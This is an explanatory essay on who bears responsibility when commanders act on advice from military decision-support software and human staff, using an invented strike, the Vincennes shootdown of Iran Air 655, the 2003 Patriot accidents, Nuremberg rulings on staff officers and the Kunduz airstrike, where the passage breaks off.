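# Military decision-support systems and who is responsible when commanders act on their advice

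## How software and advisers enter a military decision

A military decision-support system is software that gives a decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations. It does not fire weapons itself. Armed forces use such systems for supply, staffing and route planning, but the questions of responsibility are hardest when the decision is whom or what to attack, with which weapon, and when. That decision belongs to a commander, the person with legal authority to order or approve the attack. Commanders have always relied on advisers, such as intelligence analysts, staff officers and military lawyers, who inform or recommend but do not give orders. Software now does part of the advisers' work, and a commander may rely on both when approving a single strike.

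When a strike kills the wrong people, the commander is the obvious person to blame. But the commander may have seen only what a program selected and staff passed on, and other people built, tested and bought the program and supplied its data. Their share of the responsibility depends a good deal on how the decision process works.

### What counts as decision support

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross, separates rule-based systems from those that use machine learning. A rule-based system, such as a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follows instructions that a programmer wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. A machine-learning system builds its own model from examples. It labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile"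 in its training data. Such a system may cope better with problems for which nobody can write down the rules, but it can give different outputs for similar inputs, and its user may be unable to tell why it gave a particular output.

Systems also differ in how much they leave for the officer to decide. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses. A descriptive output labels a vehicle as armoured. A predictive one might put the chance that it is an enemy tank at 85%, and a prescriptive one proposes hitting it with artillery. An officer who receives only the label still has to work out what the vehicle is doing there and what to do about it, rather than just agree or disagree with a proposal.

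Military decision-support systems predate artificial intelligence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that militaries have used rule-based tools for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence. It also warns against taking the word "support" at face value, since some of these systems seem to weaken the human role. The scale has changed, however. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

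Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The same target-recognition program can be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, so the difference is whether a person has to make a decision between the program's output and the attack. In Task & Purpose, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI "controlling" it.

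A human is in the loop if no attack happens until a person authorises it. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and has a short time to veto what it is about to do. Decision support puts a human in the loop by definition, but Bode doubts that this guarantees much, because a person who comes in only at the end of the process may be "ornamental". Holland Michel has a similar concern about systems that merge many steps of analysis into one output. The user then judges only whether to trust the system, which reduces the practical difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon.

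The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compares autonomy in weapons with decision-support software partly by how much of the targeting process each covers. Autonomy in a weapon matters mostly at the end of that process, while decision-support software can be used at any stage. If the software introduces a mistake early, many people may pass it on before anyone fires.

### One strike from sensor to assessment

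In an invented case, a state is fighting an armed group that fires rockets from a river valley. Until April, the group kept rockets in a warehouse outside a small town. In May, a flour wholesaler took over the lease, and its workers load trucks at night to avoid the heat. In September, nobody on the military staff knows about the change.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle, and the warehouse would go through all six phases. The commander first sets objectives and priorities, in this case to destroy the group's rocket stocks. Operators then turn that guidance into settings for the software that searches the drone footage.

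One night the software flags the trucks as unusual and classifies the warehouse as probable rocket storage, with a score of 87 out of 100. An analyst looks at the images, agrees, and opens an electronic target folder, the database file for intelligence, planning and legal information on the site. The software retrieves older reports and drafts a summary, which repeats a March report's description of rockets in the building but leaves out the date.

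The warehouse now goes onto a list of candidates. At this point the commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not check everything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for places that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may also have a civilian use. Vetting does not move any responsibility onto the agencies, and its purpose is to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Because the warehouse scored 87, nobody asks for it to be vetted.

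A board of officers then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may fight). Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can check the target's coordinates against the list instantly, but it misses any site that nobody has entered, including the flour store.

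The next step is the target nomination, a proposal to attack a person or place. It goes to someone with authority to approve it. The air commander's staff nominate the warehouse for the next day's strikes. Software ranks the day's forty nominations by expected military value and puts the warehouse third.

A weaponeer, a specialist who matches weapons to targets, uses a program that models blast to choose a bomb for a strike on a warehouse. Another program estimates collateral damage, the incidental civilian deaths and destruction the strike would cause. It predicts none because someone has entered that the warehouse is empty at night. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to decide on such an estimate alone, and they refer strikes above a certain level of expected harm to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Because the estimate for the warehouse is zero, that strike is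 not referred to either of them.

A military lawyer reads the folder and advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the force has taken the feasible precautions that the law of war requires before an attack, such as verifying the target. A program may draft the memorandum. The commander makes the decision after receiving the lawyer's advice. *AJP-3.9* (2021), NATO's targeting doctrine, states in a footnote that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

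The commander reviews the forty nominations in half an hour, an average of 45 seconds each, and approves the warehouse. The aircrew plan and fly the mission. They must call it off if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, but they see only a roof and some trucks. The bomb kills nine workers. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the attack achieved its aim and whether it harmed civilians. The software compares images from before and after the attack and classifies the building as destroyed. An analyst records the deaths two days later, after reading social media posts from the town.

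### How an output steers a choice

No program ordered the attack on the warehouse, and a person could have stopped it at every step. But the programs' outputs made approval more likely in four ways.

They determined what the commander saw. The briefing included a score and a summary but not the date of the March report. Holland Michel gives less contrived examples, such as a map that puts a civilian building in the wrong place and so introduces an error into all the later planning. The danger is greatest when a person can learn the relevant fact only from the system. The information a display does show can also bias judgment, because people tend to overestimate how common something is when a system makes information about it easy to find.

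Decision-support software frames the options before a commander sees them. A commander given a ranked list of forty sites will naturally ask which to bomb first, and the list doesn't include options such as watching a warehouse for another week. Holland Michel notes that weaponeers sometimes adjust a strike plan until the software's estimate of civilian harm falls. They may do this in good faith, and the revised plan may well be safer, but the process can distract from the question of whether to strike at all.

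Software also affects how quickly staff must decide. In one experiment that Holland Michel cites, a planning tool cut a job from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the speed still affects the human decisions, because a fast system produces a queue of proposals that somebody has to clear. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), expects that staff who want to slow down and check will come under pressure from their colleagues. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike that the casualty-monitoring group Airwars uses to explain the technology, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's risk score, skips part of it and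 confirms the score. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, but an analyst reviewing forty targets in half an hour would have even less time, about 45 seconds for each.

The last influence is the software's authority. People tend to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. Klaus divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people miss something because the system missed it, and errors of commission, where they follow a faulty suggestion without considering alternatives. The analyst who thought nothing of the absence of guards around the warehouse, because the software had flagged nothing, made an error of omission, and accepting the 87 was an error of commission.

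Planners can rely on a software estimate even when they have reason to doubt it. In June 2015 an airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. Holland Michel recounts that the software's estimate of collateral damage was low because its model left out secondary explosions, which the factory's own explosives might cause. A military official remarked during the investigation that anyone who knew what the building was had no reasonable grounds to assume the estimate was accurate. The planners did know, and the problem was not an opaque algorithm. Operators can also trust software too little. After several false alarms, they may ignore a correct warning that civilians are present.

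Human advisers do all of these things as well. An intelligence officer chooses the photographs for the briefing, a planner leaves some options out, and a lawyer's "no objection" can sound like encouragement. A commander can ask the officer how she knows something, and can learn over months whose judgement is good. This is harder with a software score, unless the system is built to show what the score is based on. Software and advisers can also compound each other's mistakes. The analyst, the board and the lawyer all worked from the same undated summary, so their advice sounded to the commander like several independent opinions when it all rested on that summary.

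### Responsible in what sense?

People use the word "responsible" in at least four senses, and arguments about military software easily slide between them.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. The flour wholesaler is causally responsible, because the software would have flagged nothing without the night loading, but nobody would blame the wholesaler. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a post. The analyst had a duty to check how old the reports in the folder were, and would have had it even if the warehouse had been full of rockets.

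People are morally responsible for something when they deserve praise or blame for it. Suppose that a second analyst spotted flour sacks in one frame and kept quiet because the shift was ending. That analyst deserves blame despite having no formal part in the approval. Legal responsibility is what the law attaches to an act, including liability, which is a duty to bear punishment or pay compensation. If the attack broke the law of war, the state may owe compensation for the nine deaths even if no court ever convicts an individual. Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences, and it can be separate from all four. An officer may lose a post over a strike without deserving blame for it, or may deserve blame and keep the post.

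The ICRC holds firmly that humans must make the legal judgements and cannot transfer legal responsibility for them to a computer program. The US Institute for National Strategic Studies, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that a faster pace does not lessen the accountability of the people in command. These positions settle who has the duty, but not how much blame a particular commander deserves. To judge blame, philosophers usually consider two conditions, control and knowledge. These go back at least to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary.

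The control condition requires that the person had a real opportunity to act otherwise. The commander could have rejected the warehouse as a target, but having 45 seconds, only a yes-or-no choice, and colleagues who expect speed made refusal less realistic. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, describe human oversight that satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement in name while incentives, automation bias and opacity undermine it. How far such constraints excuse anyone depends on who created them. A commander who chose to fit forty targets into half an hour had control over the time pressure, even if it left little control over each decision.

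The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the facts that made the act wrong. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that automation bias, opaque systems and the use of statistical inference in place of qualitative judgement all make decision-makers less able to apply the law. Holland Michel sees a further risk that people will treat the harm from a hidden fault as blameless, like a rifle jamming. Not knowing a fact is a poor excuse when the commander could have learned it by asking, and anyone who opened the original could have seen the date of the March report. A flaw in the training data is a harder case, because the commander could have asked about it and found that nobody on the staff was able to answer. The dispute would then be about whether to use such a system at all.

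Some writers fear that decision-support systems could create a responsibility gap, in which blame seems warranted for a harm but no person or organization is an appropriate target. The commander may not have known enough to be blamed, the developers may lack control over any particular strike, and the software cannot be blamed.

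## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz. Captain Will Rogers III, who turned the firing key, believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft at once and controls the ship's missiles. On that day people decided what the aircraft was and whether to fire, so Aegis served as decision support.

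The evidence is unusually good because Aegis recorded what it tracked and which buttons many of the operators pressed, though not those pressed by Rogers or his main advisers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and comments by two of his superiors, who disagreed with him on some points.

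### The last seven minutes

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military aircraft and airliners, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. At 9:43 that morning, ship's time, the *Vincennes* opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The fight was still going on when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 9:47.

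Rogers commanded from the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles, and what he knew about the aircraft reached him through several people:

- The identification supervisor queried aircraft transponders, the radio devices that answer with a code.
- The tactical information coordinator followed the tracks on a console and called out range and altitude over a shared voice circuit.
- The anti-air warfare coordinator was the officer in charge of the ship's own air defence.
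- The force anti-air warfare coordinator, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, sat at Rogers's left. His job was to sort all this information and recommend what to do.

A tactical action officer also advised Rogers, but was busy turning the ship to keep its remaining gun pointed at the boats.

Rogers had changed the usual arrangement for the Gulf so that his best air-defence officer, Lustig, would be beside him. He moved Lustig up from anti-air warfare coordinator and gave that post to an officer who had not finished qualifying. Fogarty thought that officer ended up acting largely as a console operator. Lustig also had to radio reports to headquarters on both the boats and the aircraft, which left him less able to check anything himself.

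The ship's Aegis system picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing directive required for every track coming out of Iran. The crew checked the list of airline flights but missed Flight 655. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's official historian, attributes this partly to the darkness, a difference in time zones and the late take-off.

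At 9:50 the identification supervisor announced a military code and a possible F-14. Many people heard this, and a crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen. A minute later Lustig told the task force commander in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less had no live data link and could not check the identification. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about that time an officer behind Rogers noticed that the track was slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

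The ship was heeling in a 30-knot turn that threw books and loose equipment around the room. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because nobody had detected the radar emissions he would have expected from an F-14. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. The coordinator was using every gap on the circuit to keep people's minds on the aircraft, and was eventually shouting. Lustig passed the reports of descent on as fact, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first one.

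| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending |
| Speed | Rising slowly to about 385 knots | Increasing; some later remembered 445 to 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, a civilian signal | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, about 3 miles off its centre line | Veering off into an attack position |

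The altitude error was the easiest of these to catch. Each console had a small text readout that showed altitude, which the large screens could not. Lustig had one directly in front of him but did not check it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", by which he meant colleagues he had found reliable. Rogers didn't normally use his own readout because he thought the operators were better trained to read one, and he had his display set on the boats.

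The crew's account also went up the chain of command and reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the aircraft had been diving, was outside its corridor and was sending signals that identified it as an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared each of these statements with Fogarty's findings.

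### Where the F-14 came from

Some writers blame Aegis itself, but Fogarty's evidence contradicts the three claims made against it in *The System That Brought Down Flight 655* (1988), in Harper's: that the system mistook the Airbus for an F-14, got its altitude wrong by some 3,000 feet and determined that it was descending. If these claims were true, the crew would have deferred to a faulty machine, and the case would be one of automation bias.

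Aegis did not sort aircraft by type. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify what it was tracking. The recordings contain the correct altitude and civilian code for the whole flight. The large screen did show the label "F-14", which may be why the story that Aegis misidentified the plane has lasted, but a crew member had put the label there.

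The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 from a transponder reading that belonged to another aircraft. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, which the Airbus could not, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using code 1100 in that mode. Mode III replies are weaker evidence because both airliners and military aircraft use that mode. The identification supervisor queried the new track with a device called the remote control indicator, which picks up replies from a band of distance around the track an operator selects. The band does not follow the track unless the operator moves it by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still picking up replies from the airfield after the airliner had gone.

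Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, though he could not confirm this. The code appeared once or perhaps twice, and the Aegis file on the airliner never contained it. So the supervisor probably attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

The finding of human error was convenient for the Navy. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported suspicions in Washington that someone had leaked this explanation to protect Aegis, and the head of an Aegis office at a Navy laboratory led the technical team that went to Bahrain to analyse the recordings. But there was a second source in the crew of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, who also saw the aircraft climbing and read a civilian code.

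The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the tactical information coordinator might have mixed up the range and altitude figures.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, supports a different explanation, which came from Rogers. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. Aegis then matched this track to one that the *Sides* was reporting, changed its number to 4131 and did not alert the operators. Another ship gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. Rogers recalled asking what 4474 was doing. If an operator typed in that number,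 the system would have shown the A-6's data. The recordings show that somebody on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds at 9:52, when it was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is very close to the one crew members remembered.

Cox accepts this account. David Evans, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* of 1993, objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before 4474 could have reappeared on his screens. This shows that the A-6 did not cause the first decision. The mix-up could still have affected the final decision, which Rogers made more than a minute later, after letting the 20-mile mark pass. The account remains a conjecture because nobody has identified the operator who answered him. It also explains only the reported descent, because the crew had already decided two minutes earlier that the plane was an F-14.

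This evidence shows that Aegis was easy to misread in a hurry, not that it mislabelled the airliner. Fogarty found the system's performance excellent but asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder device follow the selected track. Crowe added that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

### Clearing the captain and his adviser

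Fogarty concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. He found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he used, the short time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone.

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who had ordered the inquiry, agreed with Fogarty about Rogers but not about Lustig. Rogers had good reason to trust an officer with five years on the ship. But Lustig had relied on one or two petty officers whose reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical, when a glance at his console would have shown the opposite. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". A less redacted copy of the US Department of Defense file shows that he rejected Fogarty's recommendation to take no action against Lustig. He issued him a non-punitive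 letter of censure for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter on 19 August, two weeks after it was issued, on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe did not think Lustig's performance was culpable. He also argued that such a letter is supposed to be a private lesson with no effect on an officer's career, which was no longer possible after so much publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, which printed Lustig's name, attributed the letter to Fogarty's panel, but it came from Crist.

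Crist and Crowe disagreed mainly about whether the bad advice had made a difference. Crowe thought it probably hadn't. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way because it was closing on the ship, was not answering, and had come from a military airfield during a battle. Crowe also doubted that the report of a descent would have been decisive on its own.

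The official defences of Rogers and Lustig are hard to reconcile. Being misinformed by his advisers excuses Rogers only if the misinformation affected his decision, and if it did, it is fair to ask why Lustig, who passed it on, should not answer for it. Crowe could reply that the circumstances alone justified firing, but Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis computer's data. Rogers had already held fire once because a single piece of evidence was missing, which suggests that a correct altitude could have made him hesitate again.

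Stress was the main excuse for the advisers. Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, and he recommended a study of stress on crews of such ships. Stress may well explain how a trained operator could report the opposite of what his readout showed. It excuses Lustig less, because his post existed partly to catch such mistakes. But he was also talking to headquarters, listening to a crowded circuit and advising a captain in a gunfight, and Fogarty recommended that nobody in that post should also have to work the radio.

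Much of the remaining blame went to Iran. Fogarty held that Iran must share the responsibility because it let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. He also called the airliner's crew negligent for not monitoring the distress frequency, which a notice to pilots had required since 1987. Fogarty's findings weaken this case. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control during the climb to listen to that frequency. The ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The control tower had not warned the pilot about the battle, but Evans doubts that the controllers could have known of it.

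In August 1988 the Reagan administration favoured paying some compensation on compassionate grounds, without accepting blame, but key members of Congress threatened to block the payment. Although it had never held any of its officers culpable for the deaths, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The agreement settled a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice, and the United States did not admit liability.

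### Who created the time pressure?

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gunfight throughout. Every official defence of his decision relies on these facts. Evans complains that the investigators dwelt on those last minutes and ignored how Rogers came to be in the gunfight.

Earlier that morning Rogers had moved the *Vincennes* 50 miles off its assigned station before a superior ordered him back. He turned around at full speed when his helicopter reported that an Iranian boat had fired on it. Cox thinks the burst was probably a warning. The helicopter's pilot admitted under oath to flying closer to the boats than his orders allowed. The *Vincennes* then crossed into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders, and Less did not know this when he gave permission to fire on the boats. He had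 understood that the boats were already closing in, but Crowe told Congress in 1992 that they had turned towards the cruiser at 9:42, a minute after Less gave permission.

Rogers told Evans that he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of the ship's missiles, and he denied ever entering Iranian waters. Evans answers that the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship and was already within range of those missiles. The evidence is also against Rogers's denial that he entered Iranian waters. Crowe at first said that the ship was in international waters, but later conceded that the Aegis recordings showed it had crossed into Iranian waters.

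If Evans is right, time pressure is a much weaker excuse for Rogers, because he helped to create it. Crowe argued that Rogers had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the battle, so a battle that Rogers need not have fought also gave him reason to think the airliner was hostile. This does not show that he was reckless about airliners in particular, and he did not start the confusion over the transponder. But a fair judgement of his decision has to start with events well before 9:47 and include the role of Less, who approved both engagements.

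Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, has made this point against his own interest. Carlson judged the aircraft harmless because it was slow and climbing, and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. When he heard that the *Vincennes* was going to shoot it down, he thought of the Aegis cruiser's better equipment and told himself, "He must know something I don't know." He said nothing over the radio, and he accepts some responsibility for that. He suspects that the investigators passed over his silence because blaming him would have meant blaming Rogers, and then Less. Carlson deferred to Aegis more clearly than anyone else that day, though he deferred to its reputation rather than its data, which supported his own judgment.

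The Navy left Rogers in command of the ship and later awarded him the Legion of Merit. Cox reports that other officers, including captains who had correctly identified the airliner, thought his aggressiveness had got him into "a jam of his own making".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq were much closer to what Harper's described. They involved Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system whose computer, unlike Aegis in 1988, classified what it tracked. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the operators' screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer's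 criteria for such missiles could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq, but they were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

The battery's operators queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The transponder had probably lost power, with no warning light in the cockpit, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode into the battery's system. The operators also couldn't see the wider air picture, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. With about a minute to act, they followed their rules of engagement.

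In April another Patriot missile killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reprints the article, lists this case too as a misclassification by the system, after which someone approved the shot.

Lustig could have corrected his mistake by looking at the console in front of him, but a Patriot operator who looked again would have seen the same false symbol. Blame requires knowledge and control. The Patriot crew clearly lacked knowledge, through no obvious fault of their own, but they did have some control. The British board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But as far as they knew, waiting meant risking their lives, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

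The Patriot operators therefore deserve much less blame than Lustig does, even if stress excuses much of his mistake. More of the blame belongs to the people who set the classification criteria, wrote the rules of engagement and sent the battery into action without its equipment. Others also contributed, including the people who planned the Tornado's route home without allowing for the Patriot batteries. The board listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The Ministry of Defence summary does not identify anyone as responsible for any of the eight factors.

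## How courts have judged military advisers and the commanders who relied on them

Neither Rogers nor Lustig stood trial, so no judge had to divide the blame for Flight 655 between a commander and his adviser. The fullest rulings on that problem come from two trials that US military tribunals held in Nuremberg after the Second World War. The advisers in those cases were all human and the killings were mostly deliberate, so the rulings only partly apply to mistaken killings or to advice from software.

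### Staff officers at Nuremberg

In the Hostages trial of 1947–48, a tribunal judged ten German generals for crimes in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. German troops had shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for guerrilla attacks, sometimes 100 for each German killed. The tribunal convicted eight of the generals and acquitted two, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner, who had both been chiefs of staff.

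Foertsch, a chief of staff tried at Nuremberg, was his commander's "first advisor" and supplied the basic information for decisions, according to the judgment reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*. He knew about the reprisals because he had signed or initialled reports of them. He also passed on orders for more, including one that suggested shooting 100 Serbs for each dead German. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges held that "mere knowledge of the happening of unlawful acts" was not enough to convict him. To be guilty, an adviser had to have ordered a crime, abetted it or taken "a consenting part" in it. As chief of staff, Foertsch ran a headquarters but had no authority of his own over troops, and he had tried to get some of the orders withdrawn or softened.

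Von Geitner had initialled or signed orders to shoot hostages. *The Hostages Trial* describes how a legal officer worked on each request for a reprisal, the commander decided, and von Geitner then prepared the text and approved its form. In a speech that the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces, a defence lawyer compared a chief of staff to a court clerk, whom nobody would blame for a judge's unjust sentence. The tribunal came close to accepting this, finding that von Geitner had taken no consenting part in the killings and could not have stopped them.

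Eight months later a different tribunal, in the High Command trial, refused to treat this as a general excuse for staff officers. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), the tribunal reasoned that a criminal idea has no effect on distant troops until somebody turns it into a workable order. A staff officer who drafts such an order, or personally acts to get it to the units that will carry it out, therefore commits a crime himself. Several defendants had testified that they softened their superiors' orders. The judges replied that officers with that much discretion could also have used it for worse ends, and were "not mere transcribers of orders".

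Walter Warlimont, deputy chief of the armed forces operations staff, worked on drafts of Hitler's 1942 order to kill captured commandos. Hitler wrote the final version, and Warlimont argued that his own responsibility ended there. The tribunal disagreed, because Hitler had used parts of Warlimont's drafts. Warlimont had also told commanders to apply the order in particular cases.

In 1941 Rudolf Lehmann, the German high command's chief lawyer, drafted an order on how troops should treat civilians in the Soviet Union. The army's chief of staff wanted military courts to keep some jurisdiction, so that troops could refer doubtful cases to them. Lehmann objected because he expected the courts to acquit people for lack of evidence, and Hitler to attack the courts for being lenient. The final order left all cases to the troops. The judges at his later trial traced this provision to Lehmann and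 not to Hitler, and thought it one of the most vicious in the order. They convicted him even though his draft was milder than the army's in other respects.

Otto Wöhler's case is the most useful for drawing out a test, because the tribunal both cleared and convicted him over the same job. As chief of staff of the 11th Army, he knew that its troops were killing captured Soviet political officers, but the judges held his commander responsible for that. He testified that he had reported one massacre to the commander, and the judges thought that if he had, nobody could have expected more of him. But he had also signed orders sending SS killing squads to particular towns, knowing what they did there. A chief of staff normally issued such orders on his own authority, and the tribunal found him guilty over them.

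Under these rulings, an adviser is guilty if he knows that a plan is criminal and uses some discretion of his own to shape it or carry it out. Knowing about a crime without the power to stop it is not enough. The rulings are not entirely consistent. Foertsch was acquitted although he had passed on unlawful orders, which looks like a crime by the second tribunal's standard. That tribunal said it accepted the law as the first had stated it and that the acquittals had depended on their facts.

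The test also does not cover an honest adviser who gets the facts wrong. Lustig would be innocent under it, however careless he was in not looking at his console.

### What a commander ought to have known

A commander who was wrong about the facts needs a different rule, which lawyers usually take from the case of Lothar Rendulic, another defendant in the Hostages trial. In autumn 1944, his army retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark, with Soviet troops behind it. He removed the inhabitants and destroyed houses, roads and ports to keep the enemy from using them. The law of war allowed this only if military necessity urgently required it, but the Soviet army did not follow as far as he had expected.

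The tribunal conceded that the danger might not have existed, but held that it had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Short days and extreme cold had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and Rendulic knew that Soviet troops had land routes and ships available. The tribunal acquitted him on this charge but sentenced him to twenty years for other crimes, including reprisal killings.

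The Rendulic rule bars courts from judging commanders with hindsight, but it does not excuse every sincere belief. The tribunal asked whether Rendulic had judged honestly and whether the facts before him could justify the decision once he had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". Lawyers now tend to ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available.

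The Hostages judges were strict about what information counted as available to a commander. He could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that had reached his headquarters, and he had to ask for more if a report was plainly inadequate. General Walter Kuntze said he had never heard of action against Jews and Gypsies in his area. The tribunal answered that reports sent to him had described it, and that he could not "close his eyes". The High Command judges were more lenient. They thought a senior commander could assume that responsible subordinates would carry out the details lawfully, and they required a "personal dereliction" before convicting, such as neglect so gross that it amounted to acquiescence.

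Both tribunals were discussing crimes by a commander's troops, not the evidence for a target, so applying their words to targeting is an analogy, though a natural one. The commander in the invented warehouse case approved a bombing based on an undated summary. Under the Hostages standard, the missing date was a reason to ask for the original report, but under the High Command standard the commander could more easily say that checking dates was the staff's job.

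### Kunduz, 2009

Colonel Georg Klein commanded a German base near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank seven kilometres from the base. The insurgents then brought in villagers to siphon off some of the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes in detail what Klein learned that night and from whom.

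Most of Klein's information came from one Afghan informant. The informant spoke to an interpreter, and a captain went back and forth between the interpreter and Klein. A staff sergeant handled the radio link with the aircraft. Infrared video showed vehicles and many people, but the people appeared only as dots of heat. Klein checked repeatedly whether civilians were present, and at least seven times he was told that there were only insurgents.

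When the first aircraft ran low on fuel, headquarters said it could send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein falsely declared that they were. The pilots of two American F-15s suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. Klein refused, and the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1:49 a.m. Nobody has established how many people died. UN investigators counted 74 civilians, while an Afghan government commission put the total at 99, of whom 30 were civilians. The dead included two sons, aged twelve and eight, of the villager Abdul Hanan.

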